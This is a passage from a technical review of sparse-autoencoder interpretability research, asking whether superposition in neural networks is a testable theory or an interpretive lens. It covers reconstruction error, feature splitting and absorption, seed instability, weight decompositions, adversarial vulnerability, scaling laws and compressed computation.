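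Engels and colleagues estimate the dense part from the gap between the fitted floor and the constant nonlinear error. The linear and nonlinear parts were about equal in their SAE with 16,000 latents, so each would be very roughly 0.155 of the variance. Subtracting 0.155 from the floor of 0.186 leaves only about 0.03 for a dense part. That is a small difference between two uncertain numbers, one of which is an extrapolation. Engels and colleagues suspect that the SAE itself introduces most of the nonlinear error, for example by giving a known feature the wrong strength.

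One known fault in SAEs is shrinkage, in which the sparsity penalty makes active latents too weak. The Gemma SAEs' reconstructions were about 10 per cent shorter than the activations. If their direction were exactly right, this shortfall would produce an error of only 1 per cent of the activations' squared length. If shrinkage were the only cause of the error, the predicted error would also point the same way as the activation, with a cosine near 1, but the measured cosine was about 0.5.

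A stronger test kept the dictionary but replaced the encoder with a slower search for the best latents on each token. This reduced the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) by 3 to 5 per cent and left the nonlinear part of the error almost unchanged. A weak encoder is therefore not the main cause of the error, although the dictionary's directions could still be inaccurate.

Better training can help more in some models. Delisle and Tan removed the dominant direction before training and added it back to the reconstruction afterwards, in effect a dense one-dimensional channel. The error outside that direction fell by 33.9 per cent in Qwen 2.5 7B but by only 0.8 to 4.9 per cent in the other models they tested.

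Dead latents complicate any curve that depends on width. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it was never active in a sample of ten million tokens. About 2 per cent of latents were dead in their smallest SAE and 65 per cent in their largest. Nominal width grew 32-fold between the two, but the number of live latents grew only about 11-fold, from roughly 1 million to 12 million. A curve drawn against nominal width would flatten for this reason alone. On Olah's account, however, some of the latents counted as dead might only be rarely active. For example, a latent for a coffee shop that appears once in a hundred million tokens would probably be counted as dead.

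Curved features also waste latents, since an SAE has to cover a curve with many straight directions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) found that Claude 3.5 Haiku represents the number of characters in a line on curved shapes. But curvature alone does not stop the error from approaching zero as latents are added. With N evenly spaced directions around a circle and one latent active at a time, the unexplained share of the squared length is about π²/(3N²), which is 3 per cent for ten latents and 0.03 per cent for a hundred. On a surface with k dimensions, the error falls only as N^(−2/k), so it could fall very slowly when k is large.

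Finally, a feature might be spread over several layers, which Templeton and colleagues call cross-layer superposition. An SAE applied to one layer would then receive only part of the feature. Engels and colleagues tried to predict the error at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B from SAE reconstructions of the components that feed into it. These accounted for 6 to 10 per cent of the error and for 4 to 14 per cent of its nonlinear part. Earlier layers therefore contain some of what is missing, but most of the error must come from elsewhere. Shi and colleagues point out that a feature can span several layers without causing any reconstruction error in one of them.

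### Variance and behaviour

A defender of SAEs can reply that the missing variance may not matter to what the model does. The training objective rewards an SAE for reconstructing high-variance directions whether or not the model uses them. Shi and colleagues describe an extreme case where changing the direction of highest variance had no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary SAE devoted 593 latents to that direction, while one trained to preserve the model's output used two. *ReSAE* (2026) reports that its SAEs for Pythia-1.4B explained less variance than ordinary ones but better preserved the model's predictions when their reconstructions replaced the activations at several layers.

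*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), by Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced the Jacobian lens. For each layer, the lens averages how small changes in the activation affect the model's final layer, at the current token and all later ones. It uses this average to find a direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving the activation along that direction makes the model more likely to produce the token now or later. The researchers approximated each activation as a sum of a few of these directions and called the result its J-space part. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, this part never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the activations' variance.

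To compare the effects of the two parts, they then divided vectors for concepts such as particular sports into a J-space part, which held 6 to 7 per cent of the variance, and a remainder. They asked the model to think of an item in a category and name it, and swapped its choice for another item. With both changes scaled to the same size, swapping the J-space part brought the new item into the model's five most likely answers on 59 per cent of trials, compared with 5 per cent for swapping the remainder.

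This test favours the J-space part, because the lens selects directions for their effect on the model's words. Questions with an unstated middle step are a fairer test. To say how many legs the animal that spins webs has, a model must first identify the animal as a spider. On 90 prompts of this kind, replacing the J-space part of the middle step with that of another concept changed the answer to match the new concept in 61 per cent of trials. Replacing the remainder did so in 28 per cent of trials, and in 6 per cent when the researchers also prevented the concept from re-entering the J-space.

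Other behaviour depended on the remaining variance. When the researchers swapped the J-space directions for "Spanish" and "French", the model named a French author instead of a Spanish-language one, but it continued a Spanish passage in fluent Spanish. The model also broke lines at the right width even after they altered the J-space directions for the character count. A part of the activation can therefore be irrelevant to one task and essential to another.

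*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, 2026) derived that the lens is biased toward directions whose effects grow from layer to layer and stay consistent across tokens and contexts. Tests on open models were consistent with this. Neither study measured how much of the J-space part an SAE misses, so the lens results show that variance is a poor guide to importance, but not whether SAE errors are important. If a tenth of the variance can determine an answer, an SAE with a small FVU could miss that tenth.

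Direct tests suggest that the missing part affects the model's predictions, though it may matter less than other variance for some tasks. Engels and colleagues replaced activations with their reconstructions, then added back either the linear or the nonlinear error. Each restored the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size. O'Neill and colleagues cite the OpenAI paper's finding that inserting an SAE with 16 million latents into GPT-4 raised its prediction loss to that of a model trained with a tenth of the compute.

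### Tested explanations and protective ones

Tests that could have clearly supported shrinkage or features spread over layers showed that each explains at most a small part of the error. The rare-feature account did better. It implied that SAEs trained on a narrow subject would leave less of the error that is linearly predictable, and O'Neill and colleagues confirmed this. That revision is progressive by Lakatos's criteria, though the evidence is weaker because the medical text they used is uniform.

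The rare-feature explanation also relies more on the core of the superposition hypothesis than the successful revisions for dense latents and circular features did. A model with 1.3 billion features would have far more features than dimensions, but the medical result doesn't show that models have that many. The same result would occur if the general SAEs had missed a few thousand common medical features.

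By contrast, Olah's suggestion that the rarest features may be impossible to find is ad hoc₁ if any remaining error can be attributed to such features. No reconstruction result would then count against the core.

The dense component concedes more. Engels and colleagues adopted a weaker hypothesis, proposed in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, that only some features have linear directions. Their formula is

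x = Σ fᵢwᵢ + Dense(x),

where the last term may be noise, nonlinear features or anything else that does not fit in a low-dimensional linear subspace. If it contains features that the model uses, then activations are not just sums of feature directions, and the additive part of the core is false as a general claim. If it contains only noise, the core survives. Since the formula allows either, it cannot decide between them.

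Their account did lead to some new predictions. For example, if nonlinear error comes mostly from the SAE itself, the size of that error should help predict the errors of larger SAEs. It did, but it reduced the unexplained part of that prediction by at most 5 per cent. These predictions concern how SAEs fail, so they don't support the core.

A sharper test of rare features would start with something the model can answer questions about but the SAE has no latent for, such as one of Olah's coffee shops. Researchers could estimate the shop's direction from activations on many prompts about it, then confirm by intervention that the model uses that direction. They could then check whether the SAE's error points along that direction whenever new text mentions the shop. If it did for many such places, at least part of the error would consist of specific features the SAE had missed. If the model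 could answer questions about these places without having a separate direction for each, Olah's estimate of the number of missing features would be unsupported.

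## Feature counts that change with the dictionary

Olah's estimate of how many features SAEs miss assumes that a model has a definite number of them. If it does, better tools should converge on the same list. Wider SAEs have latents that smaller ones lack, and they split some broad latents into several specific ones. Both differences could come from seeing more of a fixed list, as when a larger telescope shows fainter stars and resolves some single points into pairs. But some latents in wider SAEs combine latents from smaller ones, and two SAEs of the same design can differ in more than half of their latents.

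### Splitting and absorption

In Bricken and colleagues' example of feature splitting, a smaller dictionary had one latent for base64 and a wider dictionary had three. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) reports that the three respond to letters, digits and encoded ASCII characters. Splitting is compatible with a fixed list of features, because the smaller dictionary may have been too coarse.

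Absorption is harder to reconcile with the idea that latents are features. Suppose an SAE has a latent for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The general latent should be active on "lion", but it stays at zero because the "lion" latent already encodes the first letter. *A is for Absorption* (2024) found such cases by comparing SAE latents with linear probes for first letters. No SAE matched the probes, and adjusting the training settings reduced absorption but didn't eliminate it.

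The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose the network represents "lion" as a + b, where a is the direction for words starting with L, b is the direction for lions, and the two are perpendicular and of length one. An SAE with latents along a and b needs both to reconstruct "lion", at a penalty of 1 + 1 = 2. If the second latent points along a + b instead, that latent alone can reconstruct "lion", at a penalty of √2, or about 1.41. Both reconstructions are perfect, so training favours the second dictionary, even though it misdescribes the network by merging a into the latent for lions.

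### Moving latents between dictionaries

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). They tested completeness with eight SAEs, with widths from 768 to 98,304, trained on one layer of GPT-2 small. They added latents from one SAE to another, a method they called stitching, and measured whether the error fell.

They first copied latents from the SAE with 1,536 latents into the one with 768. Latents whose cosine similarity with every existing latent was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error. More similar ones tended to increase it, because they duplicated information already in the smaller SAE. Of the larger SAE's latents, 657 (43 per cent) had no close match in the smaller one. One of them responded to the phrase "make sure". When it was active, the smaller SAE's squared error was 22 per cent higher than usual, compared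 with 13 per cent for the larger SAE.

The researchers then swapped groups of similar latents, which on average lowered both the error and the number of active latents. They moved in steps from 768 latents to 12,288 by alternating the two operations.

The unmatched latents show that small dictionaries are incomplete. This would also be true if there were a fixed list of features, since a dictionary with too few latents has to leave some out. But some latents in the larger SAEs resembled several latents in the smaller one, which is more awkward for the idea of a fixed list. The larger dictionary had combined two latents instead of dividing a broad one.

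Leask and colleagues explain this with coloured shapes. Three colours and three shapes need six latents, two of which are active for each object. A wider SAE can have nine latents, one for each combination, such as "blue square", so that only one is active for each object. This lowers the sparsity penalty for the same reason that the absorbing "lion" latent does. Earlier work had predicted that the penalty would produce such combinations even if colour and shape were independent.

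### Decomposing the latents themselves

To test whether latents are atomic, the same team trained a second SAE on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The second SAE had 2,304 latents, called meta-latents, and described each direction with an average of four of them. For the latent that responds to Albert Einstein, the meta-latents included science, famous people, Germany, astronomy and words starting with a capital E.

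The researchers then gave GPT-4o-mini, an OpenAI language model, descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to identify that latent from five candidates. It chose correctly for 73 per cent of 1,000 latents, compared with the 20 per cent expected from guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar width. When the researchers replaced each meta-latent's direction with its nearest match from such an SAE and retrained the encoder, reconstruction became only slightly worse.

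This is good evidence that wide dictionaries reuse the directions of narrow ones, but does not show that "Einstein" is a compound. Networks place related features close together, so a separate feature for Einstein would probably overlap with the directions for science and Germany anyway. The second SAE also explained only 55 per cent of the variance of the decoder directions, so whatever is specific to Einstein could be in the other 45 per cent.

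Leask and colleagues concluded that no single width gives a canonical dictionary and recommended trying several widths for each task. They were unsure whether canonical units exist. They studied only two small models, and none of their SAEs were as large as those Templeton and colleagues trained.

### Dictionaries that differ only in their random seed

SAEs of different widths can represent different things, so some disagreement between them is unsurprising. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) ruled out this explanation by keeping the width fixed. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, varying only the random seed, which sets the initial weights.

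They paired the latents of one SAE one-to-one with those of the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder vectors and once using the decoder vectors. A latent counted as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time. For SAEs with 32,768 latents on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, 42 per cent of latents were shared. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, 30 per cent were shared.

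Some unshared latents had accurate descriptions, so they were not all noise, although shared latents were easier to describe on average. For example, one unshared latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its partner in the other SAE had an unrelated meaning, and the cosine similarity between the two was 0.10.

Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and found that about 35 per cent of an SAE's latents were unique to it. If each SAE found a random sample from one long list of features, the figure would be about 1 per cent. An overlap of 42 per cent would imply a list of 32,768/0.42, or about 78,000 features. Each SAE would miss 58 per cent of the latents in any other, so only 0.58⁸ of an SAE's latents would be missing from all eight others.

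A list with common and rare features could produce that result. Suppose 38 per cent of an SAE's latents stand for features that every SAE finds, and each of the others has a 7 per cent chance of appearing in any other SAE. Two SAEs would then share 42 per cent of their latents, and with nine SAEs, 35 per cent of each one's latents would appear in none of the other eight. The full list would have roughly 300,000 features. Some evidence supports this explanation, since the latents that were active least often were the ones that no other SAE shared.

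On this account, if enough SAEs were trained, every latent would eventually appear in more than one of them. Paulo and Belrose found that a curve for unique latents that levelled off above zero fitted their results significantly better than one that fell to zero. However, this is an extrapolation from nine SAEs, so it has the same weakness as the fitted floor in reconstruction error.

Overlap rose with longer training but fell when SAEs used more active latents or became wider, so the SAEs diverged as their width increased. SAEs trained with the older penalty on how strongly latents activate agreed more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller SAEs with this penalty, trained on GPT-2, had reported that over 90 per cent of latents were shared. Paulo and Belrose attribute the disagreement to the many local minima of the training loss, though they had expected SAEs at different minima to share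 more latents.

### Three ways to respond

Researchers have responded to these results in three ways, each of which gives up a different assumption.

| Response | Assumption it gives up | What it predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Features form a hierarchy | The list of features is flat | SAEs with built-in levels find the same general latents at every width and from every seed |
| The instrument is at fault | A well-trained SAE finds the network's features | SAEs also fail on artificial data with known features, while a better method converges |
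| There is no privileged inventory | One correct list exists | Different methods and seeds keep giving different lists that work equally well |

The last prediction is the hardest to test, because a future method might converge even though today's methods do not. Paulo and Belrose lean towards the view that none will. They regard an SAE's latents as one useful way of dividing up the activation space, and think its parts can always be divided further.

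### Dictionaries with levels

Matryoshka SAEs build a hierarchy into the training loss. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses a series of widths m₁ < m₂ < … < mₙ and trains the first m₁ latents to reconstruct the activation by themselves, the first m₂ to do the same, and so on, by minimising the sum of the errors at all these widths.

This counteracts absorption. Suppose the first group contains the general latent for words starting with L but not the latent for "lion". On "lion", the first group's squared error is ‖a + b‖² = 2 if the general latent stays at zero, and ‖b‖² = 1 if it is active with strength 1. The general latent therefore has to be active on "lion" to keep the first group's error low, whatever the later latents do.

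A Matryoshka SAE orders its latents from general to specific but does not record which specific latent belongs to which general one. In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) gave each latent a parent and set the latent to zero whenever its parent was inactive. Their tree SAEs matched or outperformed other SAEs on measures of splitting and absorption at many widths.

They also showed that the usual test for hierarchies can easily find false ones. The test counts one latent as the parent of another if the first is active nearly every time the second is. By this test, a latent for time words such as "today" and "morning" was the parent of one for "Republican" and "Democrat", because the time latent was weakly active on those words. A dense latent with no clear meaning counted as the parent of many others. Cao and colleagues therefore also required both latents' directions to align with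 the direction of a probe trained to detect when the child was active.

Better scores do not show that networks organize their features as trees, because the designers of a tree SAE build the tree into it. The stronger prediction is that the general levels stay the same from one SAE to the next, but the training loss does not ensure this. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that the nested constraints do not guarantee the same useful latents across training runs or levels of sparsity.

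The extra structure helps on artificial data that really is hierarchical. *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) generated activations in 768 dimensions from 16,384 known features, 10,880 of which belonged to trees. A child feature could be active only if its parent was. No SAE recovered the features perfectly, but Matryoshka SAEs matched the true directions best, even though they reconstructed the activations poorly.

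### Tests on known features

If SAEs are at fault, they should also go wrong when researchers know the right answer. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activations from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, so the additive model was true by construction. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and the correct average number of active ones.

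A small change in the training method can greatly affect how many features an SAE recovers. When all features were equally frequent, three of the four kinds of SAE explained about 67 per cent of the variance but recovered almost none of the directions. The BatchTopK SAE, which fixes the average number of active latents over a batch of inputs, matched only 3 of the 3,200 directions with a cosine above 0.8. The TopK SAE, which allows exactly 20 active latents on every input, recovered 99.9 per cent. The researchers suggest that the stricter limit left less room for alternative solutions.

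They then varied the features' frequencies over more than four orders of magnitude, which is closer to real activations. All four kinds now explained 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the directions and the others 7 to 9 per cent, mainly the most frequent ones.

The first test gave its features unusually little room. By Elhage and colleagues' compressed-sensing formula, these features need about 101 dimensions if the formula's constant is 1, and the data had only 100. In *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, Plascencia (2026) used 256 features in 64 dimensions, with at most eight active on average. By the same formula, those features need only about 28 dimensions, so they had much more room.

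Plascencia trained 200 SAEs on such data, in most cases making some child features active only when a parent feature was. Theory predicted that SAEs would merge parent and child into one latent, because in the simplest case the lowest-loss solution merges them. None of the 200 merged a pair by the study's definition, and none recovered the full set of features. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but a typical feature had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with its closest latent. Another 3,300 SAEs trained with a more common optimizer gave the same result.

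These SAEs were hardly sparse. The share of their latents that were active was 10 to 28 times the share of features active in the data, which often meant 75 or more active latents in a 64-dimensional space. That many directions can reconstruct almost any activation, so the low error means little. The failure may also be specific to this older type of SAE, but it does show that the solution with the lowest loss is a poor guide to what training produces.

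The encoder may also be a cause. Shi and colleagues report that sparse optimization, which searches for the best combination of features for each input, can recover features from a layer whose width grows roughly in proportion to the number of active features. A single linear map needs a width that grows nearly with the square of that number. An SAE's encoder is a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity, so it may need a wider layer than sparse optimization does. Mathematicians have also long known that a sparse decomposition need not be unique without further conditions on the data.

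### Partly random dictionaries

Korznikov and colleagues next asked whether the usual tests on language models can detect such failures. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and compared them with versions whose training they had restricted. In one version, the decoder directions kept their random starting values. In another, which they called soft-frozen, each decoder direction could move but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. In a third, the encoder kept its random starting values.

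The soft-frozen SAEs came close to fully trained ones on every measure:

| Measure | Soft-frozen decoder | Fully trained |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Predicting a concept from one latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact while leaving others alone | 0.73 | 0.72 |

For the interpretability score, half of the test passages made the latent active, so guessing at random would score 0.5.

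Training can still turn a "soft-frozen" direction substantially toward a feature. A unit vector that has a cosine of 0.8 with its random starting direction r can be written as 0.8r + 0.6u, where u is a unit vector perpendicular to r. If training points u at a feature, the latent's cosine with that feature is about 0.6, compared with about 0.02 expected by chance. The soft-frozen SAEs could therefore learn a good deal about the network's features, so their high scores do not show that random directions are enough.

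The fully frozen versions are a fairer test of that, and their results were mixed. An SAE with a completely random decoder explained 58 per cent of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on changing facts, well below the trained SAEs. But at one level of sparsity it matched a trained SAE at predicting concepts from single latents, scoring 0.70. Among tens of thousands of latents, a few will track almost any common concept by chance. Only about 30 per cent of latents had interpretability scores above 0.7 when the encoder was random.

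These experiments show that good scores do not confirm superposition and poor recovery does not refute it. Very different dictionaries can all achieve good scores, and most of the SAEs failed even on artificial data in which superposition was certain. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves.

Seed instability is therefore weaker evidence against a fixed list of features than it first appears. But defenders of superposition who attribute such failures to the dictionary-learning method must also discount the support the hypothesis received from the interpretable latents that the method found in 2023 and 2024.

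### A count that stays the same

Blaming the instrument also implies that a better one would converge. The best candidate so far decomposes a network's weights instead of its activations, and so belongs to a rival programme. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, studied a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters. They wrote each of 24 weight matrices as a sum of simple components,

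W ≈ Σ uᵢvᵢᵀ,

where component i reads the activation along vᵢ and writes its result along uᵢ. Training looks for components such that only a few are needed on any token. The others must be removable in any combination, including combinations that an automated search selects to do the most damage.

This requirement penalizes splitting. Suppose the method replaced one general component with ten narrow copies and counted only one as necessary on each token. The network's output would have to stay the same even with some or all of the other nine switched on, but their contributions would make the result too large and point it in the wrong direction.

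Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, one, two and four times the number of components available in the main one. Each time, 6,500 to 7,000 were live, meaning active at least once in a million tokens. They also trained transcoders with dictionaries of about 4,000 and 32,000 latents, and the number of live latents grew roughly in proportion to dictionary size. In the smaller single-layer transcoder, 57 per cent of latents had more than one close match in the larger one, whereas only 2.7 per cent of components in the smallest weight decomposition had more than one in the largest.

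The number of weight components is stable, but the components themselves vary with the random seed. Across seeds, a component's writing direction had an average cosine of 0.48 with its closest match, and its reading direction 0.52. The average was 0.81 for single-layer transcoders trained in the usual way. Transcoders trained on the network's final output, as the weight decomposition was, did slightly worse than the components, at 0.44. The usual transcoders thus have the opposite weakness, since they agree well across seeds but their number of features changes with the dictionary. The low figure of 2.7 per cent is also ambiguous, because components with no close match cannot have several.

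The count depends on the definition of "live". Under a different cutoff, based on average importance, the main decomposition had about 10,000 live components. The protection against splitting is also incomplete. After 20 steps of searching for a damaging combination, the network's output had changed moderately, but after 160 steps it bore little relation to the original. Bushnaq and colleagues doubt that a network must have one correct decomposition and suggest that it may have a space of equally faithful ones. That would fit the response that there is no privileged inventory, even if the count stayed constant.

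### Counting features and the core claim

The core claim that features outnumber dimensions needs a rule for counting features, and counting latents does not work. A six-dimensional layer that gives each of the three colours and three shapes its own perpendicular direction has no superposition. But the sparsity penalty favours the SAE with nine latents, one for each colour-shape pair. These latents overlap and outnumber the layer's dimensions, so the layer would seem to be in superposition if judged by them.

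The constant count from the weights is also not enough to show that the directions in use outnumber the dimensions. Ten thousand live components spread over 24 matrices is about 420 per matrix, fewer than the 768 independent components each matrix can hold. The directions might still outnumber the dimensions, because several matrices read from the same activations.

By Lakatos's criteria, attributing the changing feature counts to SAEs was a progressive revision. It implied that the sparsity penalty would produce combined latents and that SAEs would miss features known to be present. Leask and colleagues found evidence for the first prediction, and Korznikov and colleagues confirmed the second for most kinds of SAE. The prediction of merged pairs failed in Plascencia's experiments. All these predictions follow from how SAEs are trained and would hold with or without superposition. Their success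 therefore adds to what researchers know about SAEs but neither supports nor weakens the core claim.

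## Whether superposition is a theory or an interpretive lens

Most of the successful predictions prompted by the four anomalies depended more on auxiliary assumptions than on the claim that features outnumber dimensions. A defender of superposition can answer that the hypothesis also makes predictions unrelated to those anomalies.

The argument for calling superposition a theory is that its core claim rules out some results once researchers state their other assumptions in advance, that researchers have looked for those results, and that the core claim deserves credit for the successes. The argument for calling it a lens is that this doesn't hold for language models, because nobody can list or count a language model's features, and defenders can change what counts as a feature after a surprising result. On this view, "more features than dimensions" is a useful description that no experiment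 on a language model could count against.

### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input changed so slightly that people would still classify it the same way, but a network classifies it differently. Superposition could explain the network's error. Interference stays small on ordinary inputs because few features are active, but an attacker can raise many features at once. If 100 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.05, raising each of them by 0.1 raises the target's reading by 0.5. In 2022, Elhage and colleagues found that their toy network became more than three times as vulnerable to attack as superposition formed.

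Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a task with an exact answer. Each input contains several pieces of evidence for each class, and the correct class is the one with the greatest total. The network compresses the input x into m numbers, h = Wₑx, and computes a score for each class from h. The experimenters can add up the evidence again after an attack, so they don't count attacks that really do make another class the largest. The most efficient small change for moving the network from class s to class t is

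δ ∝ Wₑᵀ(wₜ − wₛ),

where wₛ and wₜ are the directions along which the network reads the two classes. A standard attack algorithm found changes whose average cosine similarity with this formula was 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions.

The agreement between the formula and the algorithm is weak evidence for superposition. Both layers of the network are linear, so the formula is the gradient of the difference between the two scores, and the algorithm follows a gradient too. The formula and the algorithm should roughly agree in a linear network of any width, whether or not its features overlap.

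The comparison between widths is more informative. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it gave each class a direction perpendicular to the others, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. As the number of classes grew at a fixed width, the network became steadily less robust. Stevinson and colleagues also made a riskier prediction, that an attack designed for one network should work on another only if the two arrange their features alike. With uncorrelated evidence, networks trained from different random seeds arranged the classes differently, and 5 per cent of attacks transferred. When correlations linked all the classes in a cycle, the networks arranged them in nearly the same way, and 98 per cent transferred.

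In image classifiers, the same team inserted a narrow layer before the class scores and measured how well the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's effects on classes other than the original and the target. For ten classes, the correlation was 0.89 with two dimensions and 0.16 with ten. Some of the correlation at two dimensions is unavoidable, because ten scores computed from two numbers have to move together. Attacks still succeeded at ten dimensions, unlike in the toy task. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability.

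Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested causation in the opposite direction. Training toy networks to resist attacks reduced the number of features the networks stored per dimension. Gorton and Lewis had no direct measure of superposition for ResNet18, an image classifier, so they used SAE error instead. As they had predicted, SAEs reconstructed the activations of robust versions more accurately. In a footnote, they argue that from a Popperian perspective their hypothesis should get credit for predicting something surprising, even if someone later finds another explanation.

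The prediction was new and it succeeded, and this success supports the superposition hypothesis together with the assumption that SAE error measures superposition. But SAE error has several other suspected causes. A classifier that has learned to ignore brittle patterns in images might have less to represent, which would make its activations easier to reconstruct even if no directions overlapped. None of these experiments involved a language model.

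### Loss and width

A language model's loss, its average prediction error, falls roughly as a power of the model's size. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, derived such a law from a version of the 2022 toy network. They controlled the degree of superposition by shrinking the feature directions during training or pushing them towards length one.

Suppose the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i^α. With little superposition, a network with m dimensions stores roughly the m most common features and ignores the rest. Its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the ignored features, which falls as 1/m^(α−1) if α is above 1. With strong superposition, the network stores all the features and the loss comes from interference. The typical squared overlap between nearly perpendicular directions is about 1/m, so the loss falls as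 1/m for any α up to about 1.5.

Token frequencies in language have an α close to 1, which implies an exponent near 0 with little superposition and near 1 with strong superposition. Liu and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04 in four families of open language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. Researchers already knew that loss follows a power law, but the predicted exponent of 1 has no adjustable parameter, so on Worrall's account the match supports the derivation. The derivation also depends on the core, because the interference exists only if features outnumber dimensions.

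The derivation treats each token as a feature, however, so it has little bearing on the features inside a model. Liu and colleagues found that the squared overlaps between the models' output directions for tokens fall roughly as 1/m, but so do those between random directions. An earlier theory also predicts that loss falls as 1/m. It treats a network's parts as independent estimates whose noise averages out, although Liu and colleagues think it applies mainly to networks with more capacity than their task needs.

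Depth is a further complication, because wider models usually have more layers. *Emergent Inverse-Depth Scaling From Nonlinearity In Attention* (2026) cites evidence that loss also falls inversely with depth. Liu and colleagues estimate that the number of parameters in the Chinchilla models grows with width m as m^2.52. The number of parameters is roughly proportional to m² times the depth, so depth grows as about m^0.52. A loss that depended only on depth would therefore have an exponent of about 0.52 in m, and one that depended on both width and depth would have an exponent between 0.52 and 1. The measured exponent of 0.91 suggests that width matters more, but isolating the effect of width would require models that vary in width at a fixed depth.

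### Mixture-of-experts models

Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that mixture-of-experts models would have less superposition, and in toy networks they do. In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) gave an ordinary network 100 features and 20 dimensions, then divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts (blocks of which only a few process each input). The more experts there were, the fewer features the network stored per dimension, down to about one. The ordinary network stored the most features per dimension and reconstructed its inputs more accurately than the mixture-of-experts networks.

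The match with the 2022 prediction is loose. Elhage and colleagues expected less superposition in mixture-of-experts models because these models can have more neurons, but Chaudhari and colleagues found less even with the total number of neurons held constant. They also did not find the abrupt changes seen in ordinary toy networks, where a small change in sparsity or importance can switch a feature from its own dimension to a shared one. They concluded that mixture-of-experts models "cannot be explained mechanistically through the same lens". The prediction of less superposition therefore held, but the account of when features share dimensions did not carry over.

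Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) ran the nearest test on language models in *The Expert Strikes Back*. They trained probes for 58 concepts in 12 models and limited each probe to between 1 and 64 neurons. In mixture-of-experts models, a probe on a single neuron was often nearly as good as one on many, while in ordinary models it was usually much worse. OLMoE, which has seven billion parameters but uses about one billion per token, did better than an ordinary seven-billion-parameter model from the same family. The gap was larger in models that use a smaller share of their experts on each token.

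This tests for polysemantic neurons rather than overlapping directions. Herbst and colleagues also tested each expert only on tokens the model sent to it. An expert that receives a narrow range of text has fewer unrelated things to respond to, so its neurons would look more specialised even if the model's features overlapped as much as before. A direct test would have to compare how many features each kind of model can recover per dimension.

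### Computation in superposition

A network computes in superposition if one of its layers evaluates more nonlinear functions than that layer has neurons. Shi and colleagues describe proofs that this is harder than storing features. For some families of logical tasks, a network of fixed depth needs more width to compute the answers than a layer needs to store them.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, seemed to have trained a network that could do it. The network had 50 neurons and had to compute the ReLU of each of 100 inputs. Each input was rarely active, and lay between −1 and 1 when it was. An obvious strategy is to compute 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignore the rest. Ignoring an active input gives an average squared error of 1/6, so the average over all 100 is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower error. But Braun and colleagues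 suspected that its solution depended less on sparsity than superposition should, and they more cautiously called it "compressed computation".

Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the design. The network also carried its inputs past the neurons to the output, in 1,000 dimensions, along random directions that overlapped slightly. Training therefore rewarded the neurons for producing

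y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where the matrix M mixes a little of each input into the targets for the others. When the researchers set M to zero, the network did no better than the obvious strategy. A network trained with M also fell back to that level when they continued its training without M. Its advantage had come from fitting the mixing term.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, removed the mixing term and changed the loss from the average squared error to the average fourth power of the error. Squared error treats one error of 1 and a hundred errors of 0.1 as equally bad. With fourth powers, the single large error is a hundred times worse, so training should favor small errors on every function over complete failure on half of them. Networks trained on squared error still learned only 50 of the 100 functions.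 With every larger exponent tested, from 2.5 to 8, the networks learned all 100 about equally well.

In the trained network, each input activated its own combination of five to seven neurons, and each neuron belonged to 10 to 12 combinations. When the researchers placed one input's neuron values on another input's neurons, the strongest output was the one for the second input in every case they tried. A simplified network with the same combinations but only three adjustable numbers had a loss 13 per cent higher than the trained network's, while ignoring half the functions gave a loss about 28 times as high.

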